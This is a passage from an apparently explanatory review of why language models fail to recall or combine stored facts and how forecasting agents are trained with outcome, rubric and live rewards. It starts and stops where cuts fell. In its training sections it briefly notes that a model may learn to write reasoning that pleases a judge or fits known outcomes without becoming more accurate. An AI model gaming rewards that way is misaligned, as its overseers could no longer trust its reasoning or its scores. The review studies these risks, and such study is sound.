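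A shortage of layers doesn't easily explain the effect of filler. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't carry an intermediate answer from a late layer back to an early one, as a written name does. It gives the model more positions to compute in parallel, but no more layers in sequence. Models must therefore have been failing some questions for another reason, such as weak recall. Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52% on better-known facts, which is consistent with weak recall, but Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%.

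A second comparison does suggest that models do worse when steps must happen in sequence. One set of questions asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as a person's age at death and the number of plays Shakespeare wrote. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. Another set asked for the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum, and Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini to 36.0%. The model can recall the two numbers in parallel, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. The second set had no atomic numbers among the numbers to be added, but this probably matters little, because both models did about as well on sums that included them.

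Opus 4.5 had much less trouble when the prompt contained a table of the possible facts for each step. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, it correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It could follow a chain of exact matches without writing anything down, so its main difficulty was recalling each fact from its weights in time for the next step.

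### Recalling an attribute but failing to compare by it

Some questions require a model to do something with a fact it recalls, even when they don't require a second fact. *Physics of Language Models*, a series of studies that train models on controlled text, calls this knowledge manipulation. In one part of the series, models trained on biographies of invented people could recall a person's attribute but failed to classify people by it, or to compare two people, unless they wrote the attribute down first. For example, a model could state someone's month of birth but not reliably answer a question that depended on whether the month was in the first half of the year.

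This probably happens because training on the biographies teaches a model to produce the attribute as the next words after a name. To classify a person by that attribute, the model must represent it in a layer early enough for later layers to use it. This failure to use a fact differs from the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction cannot recall it in the other.

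The result doesn't hold for every kind of manipulation in larger models. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for example, could usually add recalled numbers without writing out the steps.

A later part of the series shows that some models fail even when they don't have to recall anything. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of up to 8 billion parameters from scratch on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years and linked three other people to them, for example by stating that Bob and Ann were born in the same year. The model then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing among the three years. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%, but lost most of that lead when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text.

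These models had not been trained as assistants, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger ones may well learn the skill. Opus 4.5's results with tables in the prompt suggest that at least one has. The smaller models' failure still shows that poor access to stored facts isn't the only obstacle to combining them. Their high scores on standard knowledge benchmarks didn't reveal this failure.

### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

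A model can also know a general rule and fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few typical ways, so a small set of well-chosen questions can rule those out. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone correctly but still misinterprets the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

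Their main test uses a definition as the keystone. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 211 of the 224 definitions right (94.2%). The table shows how often they failed to use a concept they had correctly defined.

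| Task | What the model had to do | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether an example fits the concept | About 28% |
| Generation | Produce an example that meets given conditions | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

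The published error rate for classification is 55% because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the raw rate so that guessing would score 100%. The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that this makes the numbers look worse, and halves the rates for all three tasks. But the paper doubled only the classification rate, as the published standard errors confirm. With about 30 examples per model, a 43% failure rate in generation should have a standard error of about 9 points, which matches the published figure. Doubling a 21.5% rate would give a standard error of about 15 points. The 40% rates for generation and editing are therefore the actual percentages of wrong answers.

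The post's other objections are stronger. Students memorise definitions that they cannot apply, so a correct definition isn't proof of understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of errors that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. Their results therefore show that models often misapply concepts they can define, but not that they do so in a way people never would. Some of the marking also depended on judgement. For the psychology examples, behavioural scientists hired online labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

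The researchers also tested each model's consistency by having it produce an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then asking it separately whether the result fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, o3-mini in under 2% and DeepSeek-R1 in 2%. The last two are reasoning models, trained to write out steps before they answer. Greater consistency didn't mean better use of the concepts, since R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 36% for DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without that training.

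In another automated test, a model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded its own answers. After removing the doubling, its grades were wrong by its own standard 31% of the time. The paper calls this a lower bound on misunderstanding, on the grounds that a model that wrongly rejects a right answer has also misunderstood something. In the published example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected the answer. It could have misunderstood cousins or just miscounted generations.

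The same distinction appears in research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) separates questions about what a character believes from questions about what the character will do given that belief, and subtracts the second score from the first. The difference is close to a retrieval–prediction gap for stories. But predicting behaviour also takes common sense and knowledge of causes, so a model could identify the belief, use it properly and still make a wrong prediction because it lacks one of these.

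*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible reasons for such gaps between knowing and doing. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when prompted, or it may represent the right belief without connecting it to its choice of action. Models perform better when prompted to consider what others believe, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the third. The book notes that people also find it hard to act on what they know. A decisive experiment would alter a model's internal representation of a belief during a cooperative game and check whether its moves changed.

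### When the right answer is an unusual piece of text

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues trace some of these failures to training. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, a task known as autoregression. The researchers argue that this makes models better at common tasks and more likely to give answers whose wording is common, even when how common the task or wording is should not matter.

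Their argument uses Bayes' rule. A model looks for the most probable output given its input, and

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. When a model decodes a message, only one answer fits, so the first factor should be zero for every other answer and the second should make no difference. But a model's estimate of the fit is never exact, so the second factor can influence the result.

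One test used a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. A message decoded to "their names were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose the model estimated how well each word fit the cipher text at 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed", and that "changed" is 20 times as common in such a sentence. Multiplying fit by relative frequency gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for "changed", so the model favors the wrong word. If the estimates were 0.999 and 0.001, the products would be 0.999 and 0.02, and the right word would have a 98% chance. Word frequency therefore matters most when the model's estimate of the fit is uncertain.

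The 2024 journal version of *Embers of Autoregression* tested five models on eleven tasks. One task was to decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages that were ordinary sentences but only 13% of those that were improbable strings of words. It scored at least 50% on the three most common shifts and below 3% on all the others, although the method is the same for every shift. A shift of 13, which people use to hide spoilers, is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. GPT-4 also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

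GPT-4 could presumably have stated the general rule for decoding any shift, but it succeeded mainly on the shifts it had often seen. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so the weakness varied between models. McCoy and colleagues say only that rare tasks and answers are harder for models, not impossible, and they note that written reasoning can improve accuracy substantially.

Later in 2024, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group tested whether this was still true of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. o1 did far better than earlier models on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9%) about as accurately as from the first letters (100%), though it used far more tokens. On harder tasks, the gap between common and rare versions returned. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the words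 alphabetically than in reverse. o1 also still did better when the answer was more probable. Its accuracy in decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

Explicit instructions also help. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) had models write step-by-step instructions for a task and then follow them. On ciphers, this helped most with uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions included how to continue from one end of the alphabet to the other. This is consistent with the Bayesian argument, since careful steps improve the estimate of which answer fits. The models tested went up to o3-mini and did not include the current generation.

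### Which of these could explain a failed forecast?

Two-hop failures and failures to compare by an attribute mostly affect models that answer immediately. Forecasting agents write plans and notes, and whatever they write down is available to every layer, so these failures can't explain most of these agents' errors. The failures could matter if a test requires an immediate answer, or if an agent never writes down the fact it needed. Writing out the steps helps only if the model picks the right facts to write down, which seemed to be hard for SciPredict's models.

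Misapplied concepts are a more plausible cause, because models sometimes still misapplied concepts when they wrote out their reasoning. Most models could probably explain why a forecaster should revise a poor first estimate when new evidence arrives, but in *FutureSim*, models that started from a weak agent's forecasts revised them too little. To show that this is the same problem, researchers would have to ask each model to state the principle and make a forecast, then check whether it fails to follow a principle it has stated correctly.

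Favoring what is common in text could also distort models' forecasts. Tu and colleagues found that models predicted steady trends in laboratory results more often than such trends occurred, as one would expect if they are common in textbooks. But favoring the usual outcome often helps in forecasting, as it would have for the token unlocks that Tokenomist studied. It leads to errors when an outcome is more common in text than in reality, or when the case is an exception.

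None of these explanations applies to facts that the model's weights don't contain, such as the recent wallet data that some of CryptoBench's prediction questions required. They also can't explain errors on outcomes that were due to chance.

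## Is finding facts really the easier half?

When a model has to answer from its weights, finding the fact is often harder than reasoning from it. Even leading models fail to recall many facts they have stored, and some models that are good at competition maths recall facts poorly. This differs from the usual account of the retrieval–prediction gap, which is that models find facts well but reason badly from them.

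### Stored but not recalled

A model that answers wrongly from memory may never have learned the fact, or may have learned it but failed to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to distinguish these cases. The test asks ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

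To test storage, the researchers gave a model the article's text up to the point where the answer appeared. In one task the model had to finish the sentence, and in another it had to answer a question about the fact. It tried each task eight times, and the fact counted as stored if more than half of its answers to either task were right. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four differently worded questions, two asking for the club and two for the band. The model had to pass all four. They ran the recall test both with and without reasoning before the answer, but ran the storage test only without reasoning.

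The researchers tested 13 models. The strongest, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning and 11% to 12% with it. Small models more often lacked the fact. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, but more of the remaining errors were failures of recall.

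Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because a model had to pass only one of two storage tasks but all four recall questions. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74.0% when it reversed that order. With only the first kind of question, GPT-5's recall failure rate would have been about 17%, still several times the share of facts it had not stored. The article text could also have helped models guess facts they had never stored, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable ones.

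Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. It recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had usually attributed errors about rare facts to models' limited capacity to store them. For the strongest models, recall seems to be the bigger problem, at least with facts prominent enough to appear on Wikipedia.

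### The reversal curse

GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this kind of failure, in which a model that learns a fact in one order often cannot produce it in the other.

The researchers' best evidence comes from tests on invented people, because they knew exactly what the model had read about those people. They trained GPT-3 on sentences that linked a name to a description, such as the composer of a fictional work. When the sentences put the description first, GPT-3 could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the sentences put the name first, GPT-3 never supplied the right name from the description, and it gave that name no higher a probability than a random name.

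The results for real people are less clear. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parents in those pairs, it named the child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. The researchers suspect that few texts mention the parent first, but they could not check GPT-4's training data.

Berglund and colleagues interpreted the reversal curse as a basic failure of deduction during training, since "A is B" implies "B is A". They also found that models easily reverse a fact given in the prompt, so the models understand the logic. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that ordinary statements are rarely reversible. For example, "night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse only for relations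 with a valid inverse, such as parent and child. The objection doesn't explain the failures with Tom Cruise or the invented composers, because those facts can be reversed.

Calderon and colleagues instead propose that models have learned the link in both directions but cannot always recall it. When they offered the answers as multiple-choice options, nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. But this doesn't prove that the models stored the link both ways. If Oasis is one of the options, a model can check where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned.

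Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. They trained small models to fill in hidden words, so that a model sometimes had to predict the first-named thing from the second. On invented celebrities, this raised accuracy in the reverse direction from near zero to 45% for one model and 86% for another. If the training never hid the first-named thing, accuracy stayed at zero. Inside the models, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and they found no simple transformation that turned one into the other, though they could not rule out a more complicated one.

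The curse therefore makes retrieval hard to separate from reasoning. A model fails at what looks like a lookup because it didn't draw a simple inference from the fact when it learned it.

### How reasoning helps a model remember

GPT-5's deficit on reversed questions fell from 9 points to 2 when it reasoned before answering. In Calderon and colleagues' test, models built for reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This suggests reasoning mainly helps a model recall what it has already learned.

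Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why this works for questions that need only one fact. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to match the original length. The table shows the share of factual questions the model answered correctly in a single attempt, for two question sets.

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
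|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning whose stated facts were all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Filler alone produced more than three quarters of the gain from ordinary reasoning, so extra computation accounted for much of the benefit. But on SimpleQA Verified, more than about 2,000 tokens of filler made the results worse. Ordinary reasoning still did clearly better than filler on a measure that gives more weight to success over many attempts.

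The content of the reasoning explains some of that lead, because recalling related facts can help the model recall the answer. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but it got the answer when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model its own list with the answer removed, and it was right again. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king instead.

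But a model may invent some of these related facts. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when every stated fact was correct and 32.2% of the time when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but the two still went together when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. This doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers. The last row of the table shows the possible gain from discarding reasoning that contains false facts, which the researchers identified by checking each fact with a web search.

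### Training a model to recall what it already knows

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Developers use it mostly to improve reasoning in maths and programming. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to improve recall by rewarding short, correct answers to factual questions, given without written reasoning. They removed every test question that asked about a fact in the training set.

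The three main models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, improved by an average of about 27% relative to their original scores. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. The models had not practised the tested facts, so they must have become better at recalling facts they already had, or at guessing.

Repeated sampling supports the first explanation. One or two attempts after training were as likely to include the right answer as 16 to 32 attempts before it. With 256 attempts, the untrained models nearly matched the trained ones. Some of the later correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so counting them overstates how many facts the models had stored.

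The hardest training questions were the most useful. For about 18% of the training questions, the right answer never appeared in 128 attempts before training. Training only on questions of this kind produced 83% of the full gain on average, because right answers occasionally appeared during training and the reward made them more likely. But when right answers are too rare across a whole dataset, there is almost nothing to reward. On SimpleQA, where the models started at 4% to 5% accuracy, none improved by as much as one percentage point.

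Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained GPT-OSS-20B, a model that can reason before answering, and got a similar result. Its score on TriviaQA quiz questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. When answers had to match the reference exactly, the score rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. Much of that larger gain therefore came from phrasing answers as the test expected.

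### Two tests on which recall stays poor

*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items, such as which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award in certain years. The score rewards complete lists and penalises invented items. Without reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5%. With reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 60.7%.

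GPT-5.4 scored 24.9% on questions that asked for details about each item, compared with 44.5% on questions that asked only for a list. An item counts only if all its details are right, which probably explains some of the difference.

Formatting errors also lowered scores, but they don't explain most of the shortfall. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6%, and a search of its full answers that ignored format found only 40.2% of the expected content. When the researchers gave it the Wikipedia page, its score rose to 84.7%. All nine models tested this way gained between 34 and 65 points. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran conclude that the models lack knowledge, but a page would help just as much if they had stored the facts and failed to recall them. GPT-5.4 mini improved from 27.0% to 36.2% with reasoning alone, so it had probably stored at least some of the missing facts.

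*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests recall of disputed facts. Its benchmark, ElephantBench, has 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A model gets full marks only if it reports both accounts. Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, got full marks on 52.4% of the questions, gave one account on 45.3%, and failed completely on only 2.4%.

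These results are weaker evidence of poor recall than the headline score suggests. The example question asks what birth date "was reported", so a model could know both dates and give only the one it considers correct. In two cases Pan and colleagues describe, a model gave both accounts without reasoning, but with reasoning it treated one as the consensus and left out the other. But reasoning also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, so some omissions were failures of recall.

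ElephantBench also has a version of its questions that describes the person or thing instead of naming it. A model has to work out that the nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity is Mother Teresa before it can recall her birth date. Across eight leading models, the average difference between the two versions was only 0.65 points and not statistically significant. The extra step lowered their scores little, if at all, whereas models often fail two-hop questions when they must answer immediately.

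### Models that reason better than they recall

Models have made rapid progress in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a hard benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). When the tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Astra did not take any of the recall tests above, so this result doesn't show that it reasons better than it recalls.

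The Gemma 4 family does fit that description. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the 31-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% on the 2026 AIME maths competition without tools, compared with 20.8% for Gemma 3 27B. The main training data ends in January 2025, so the model cannot have memorised the problems from that data. On ElephantBench, even with reasoning, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model gave both accounts only 11.9% of the time and failed completely on 29.5% of the questions.

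Scores on such different tests are hard to compare, since ElephantBench might be harder than AIME. ListQA allows a fairer comparison because it uses the same questions with and without the Wikipedia page. Gemma 4 31B scored 16.0% from memory and GPT-5.4 mini scored 27.0%. With the page, Gemma scored 80.5% and GPT-5.4 mini 75.8%. Gemma was worse at recalling the facts but better at using them, although using them mostly meant finding and filtering rows in a table. This is firmer evidence of a reversed profile than Gemini 2.5 Pro's CryptoBench result, which depended on about one question.

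Ma and Hewitt's results suggest that recall depends more on a model's size than mathematical skill does. The table shows scores with reasoning on MATH competition problems and two sets of factual questions.

| Model | MATH | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 64.9% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 85.8% | 55.1% | 28.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.9% | 60.1% | 30.7% |
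| GPT-5.2 | 90.4% | 90.8% | 57.0% |

The smallest model solved nearly two thirds of the maths problems but answered only about an eighth of the quiz questions. GPT-5.2, which is presumably far larger, did equally well on both. This may be because a single mathematical method solves many problems, while a model has to store each fact separately. The models also differ in their training, so size may not fully explain the difference in their results.

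### Deduction is not the same as judgement

These results contradict the broad claim that models cannot reason from facts. A maths problem supplies the facts, the answer follows from them, and many models now solve most such problems. Guo and colleagues' description of GPT-5 as "almost incapable" of reasoning from facts therefore can't be true of deduction in general. Models still have limits in deduction, as the long Prolog proofs showed.

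The results are much weaker evidence of judgement under uncertainty. To forecast a token's price, a model has to decide how much weight to give an unlock, the wider market and the token's history, and there is no way to prove that it chose the right weights. Good performance in maths doesn't guarantee good judgement, partly because judgement is harder to train. A developer can check a maths answer immediately and reward the model if it is correct, but a forecast may take weeks to resolve, and chance can make a good one look wrong.

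CryptoBench's prediction questions mix deduction and judgement, so a low score could come from a failure at either. If the model had to rely on its weights, the low score could also come from a failure to recall a fact it had stored.

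## Can training or better tools narrow the gap?

Guo and colleagues called for architectures designed for prediction. Researchers can test whether the architecture is the problem by keeping the same network and training it on outcomes or giving it better tools. If its forecasts improve, the architecture wasn't what held it back before. Several groups tried this in 2026, and forecasts usually improved. But most measured only forecasting, and a higher prediction score narrows the retrieval–prediction gap only if the retrieval score rises by less.

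### One question, from search to reward

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket whose outcomes they already knew. They gave each question a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before the outcome. The model could search the web up to three times, read pages and look up financial data, while filters removed material from after the cutoff. It then had to state a probability *p*. With *y* = 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the reward was

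$$\text{reward} = 1 - (p - y)^2.$$

A missing answer earned 0.55. A forecast of 50% always earns 0.75, so refusing was a losing policy.

The model made eight attempts at each question, and the training compared each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose a smaller group of four attempts predicts an event with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.96, 0.84, 0.64 and 0.36, with an average of 0.70. The training then makes the model more likely to repeat the searches and reasoning from the first two attempts, and less likely to repeat those from the other two.

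### Why outcomes teach slowly

Outcomes give slower and noisier feedback than checks on maths or code, and a bad forecast often scores higher than a good one. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and forecasts are scored as one minus the squared error. If the event happens, an overconfident forecast of 90% scores 0.99, while the correct forecast of 70% scores 0.91. The overconfident forecast therefore scores higher 70% of the time, even though its average score is lower (0.75 compared with 0.79). It would take about 84 independent questions for that difference in averages to reach twice its standard error.

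Training on past questions avoids the wait for outcomes, but luck still affects whether a forecast turns out to be right. The outcome also doesn't show which of an agent's many steps deserved the reward. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a model may learn to write reasons that fit the known result instead of beliefs that the evidence supported.

One of Afifi and colleagues' published examples shows how poor research can earn a high score. The question, dated 11 June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. In its early notes, the trained model still listed what he might do "if elected 2024" as an open question. It eventually put the probability at 20%. The meeting didn't happen, so the forecast would have earned 0.96.

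In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions. Attempts with reasoning errors reached the right outcome about as often as attempts without them.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that rewarding only right answers can worsen calibration even as accuracy rises, because a confident error is treated the same as a cautious one. A Brier reward avoids this, but it gives models little reason to attempt hard open-ended questions. For these, *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that rewarding both accuracy and the Brier score worked best.

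### Training on tomorrow's events

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided leaked outcomes by training a model on events that hadn't happened yet. At 20:00 each day, the system gave the model 500 questions about the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature would be 84–85°F. The model attempted each question four times, searching the web at least once per attempt. At 20:30 the next day, the system collected the outcomes, calculated the rewards and updated the model's weights. It discarded about 36% of the questions because it found no outcome for them in time.

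Han and colleagues trained three small open models, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for eight days in the April 2026 version of the system. They then tested each day's version of each model on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved as training went on, with gains in most subjects. They plot these gains as curves but don't give the numbers.

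The study cannot distinguish better searching from better judgement. It also didn't block access to prediction markets, so the models could have learned to copy the market price.

### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the result

In 2026, Chai and colleagues introduced DeepForecaster, which is based on the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They trained it using scores for its reasoning, without using the outcomes.

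The researchers first gave the agent a "fold" tool. To fold, the agent writes down its current probabilities, evidence, past searches and remaining tasks. The software then deletes the raw search results, which an ordinary search agent would keep in its growing prompt. The researchers taught the model to use this tool by fine-tuning it on worked examples from 1,646 questions. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 680 questions. Another model, GLM-5.2, scored each stretch of work between folds on its searches, treatment of evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. The reward was the average score, between 0 and 1, or −1 if there was a serious fault such as an invented fact.

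The table gives live results from late August and September 2026 on 229 ForecastBench questions, 126 Polymarket questions and three weeks of FutureX. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Set-up | ForecastBench (Brier) | Polymarket (Brier) | Polymarket accuracy | FutureX level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, ordinary search agent | 0.198 | 0.221 | 69.8% | 53.6% |
| Untrained, with folding | – | 0.193 | 71.4% | – |
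| Fine-tuned, with folding | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% | 67.9% |
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% | 67.7% |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% | 73.5% |
| Market price | – | 0.134 | 81.7% | – |

On the Polymarket questions, folding improved the Brier score by 0.028 without changing the weights. Fine-tuning improved it by a further 0.031, and PPO by another 0.015. The PPO model got one fewer question right than the fine-tuned model, so its gain came from better probabilities. All 26 of its forecasts with more than 90% confidence were correct, whereas the untrained model was right only 77% of the time when it was more than 80% confident. On ForecastBench, most of the gain came from PPO. The study gives no confidence intervals, and PPO's gain of 0.015 on the 126 Polymarket questions could easily be luck.

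Marking the reasoning gives immediate feedback on a particular stretch of work, without waiting for the outcome, and gives no extra credit for a lucky guess. Chai and colleagues prove that such marks can give the same average direction of learning as outcomes, with less noise, if each mark equals the change in the expected final score that the work produced. The marks they used measure general quality, so the proof doesn't apply to them. A model could also learn to produce reasoning that gets high marks from the judge without becoming more accurate.

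The results don't establish that marking the reasoning works better than marking outcomes, because the same model was not also trained on outcomes. It is also unclear how much the separate marks for each stretch contributed. Without folding, when each whole attempt got one mark, PPO lowered accuracy on Polymarket to 65.1% while GRPO raised it to 73.8%, but those versions also skipped the fine-tuning.

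### Learning before the outcome arrives

In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe Milkyway, an agent that adds to its own instructions while its model's weights stay fixed. It returns to the same open question several times and compares its notes. If a later visit turns up a source it should have checked earlier, it writes itself a short instruction for the next visit. The instructions cover which factors to track, how to handle evidence and when to stay uncertain, but they may not contain facts or predicted answers.

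With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, Milkyway scored 60.9% on FutureX in March 2026, compared with 44.1% for GPT-5.4 with ordinary search. Milkyway's score comes from the last of its three visits, when more evidence may have been available. In a fairer test, each version forecast the same questions on each of the four days before the outcome, with the same model, tools and limits. The table shows how many points each version gained between the first day and the last.

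| Model and date | Questions | No memory | Free-form notes | Milkyway's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | +0.9 | +6.0 | +14.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | +7.8 | +7.8 | +16.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | +3.7 | – | +13.0 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | +4.5 | – | +15.5 |

The instructions helped all three models, but the last three rows probably use the same 28 questions, so nine points is fewer than three full answers.

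In the paper's main example, the agent had to predict a figure for migration into China's Hebei province, which turned out to be 4.48. On its first visit it used the wrong statistic and predicted 35.20. It ended at 5.24, while the versions without instructions ended near 27. Wei and colleagues credit an instruction to use a particular live page from the Chinese company Baidu. However, the forecast had already dropped to 5.46 on the second day, before any instruction could take effect. The instructions therefore can't have led the agent to the right statistic, though they may have kept it from switching back. The agent corrected its forecast by finding the right evidence rather than by reasoning better from it.

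### The same questions with the answers hidden

The Agentic Time Machine is mainly a way to test forecasters on past events. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (June 2026), Chai, Zheng and colleagues had a language model check every search result and remove pages that were too recent or revealed the answer. They ran agents on 61 past FutureX questions with and without this filter.

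Without the filter, an agent can look up the outcome, so running the same questions with and without it compares prediction with retrieval. GPT-5.4 scored 64.4% without the filter and 33.1% with it, a gap of 31 points. Four other models had gaps of 25 to 37 points. The filter is given the right answer and sometimes removes older pages that only hint at it, which would overstate the gaps.

The same study tested how far better organisation could raise the lower score. All the results below are for GPT-5.4 with the answers hidden.

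| Set-up | Score |
|---|---|
| No tools | 15.1% |
| One agent with web tools | 33.1% |
| Majority vote of five agents | 36.8% |
| Planner, two to four researchers and an editor | 39.5% |

In the last set-up, the planner gives each researcher a different line of enquiry, such as past frequencies or recent indicators, and the editor combines their reports. Web access added 18 points and teamwork about 6 more. The team's lead over the majority vote is small for a test of 61 questions, though the team also led on 80 Polymarket questions (65.0% compared with 62.3%) with far fewer rounds of tool use. If the team were no better than one agent at looking up outcomes, its gap would be 25 points instead of 31. The team was not tested without the filter.

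### Finding evidence, weighing it and stating a probability

In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating these skills. They trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 Polymarket events, with forecasts at several dates before each outcome. They then saved the articles the model had found before and after training, and had four models forecast from each set without tools. The Brier scores here sum the errors across all of a question's options, so they can reach 2.

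| Model that read the articles | No articles | Untrained model's articles | Trained model's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
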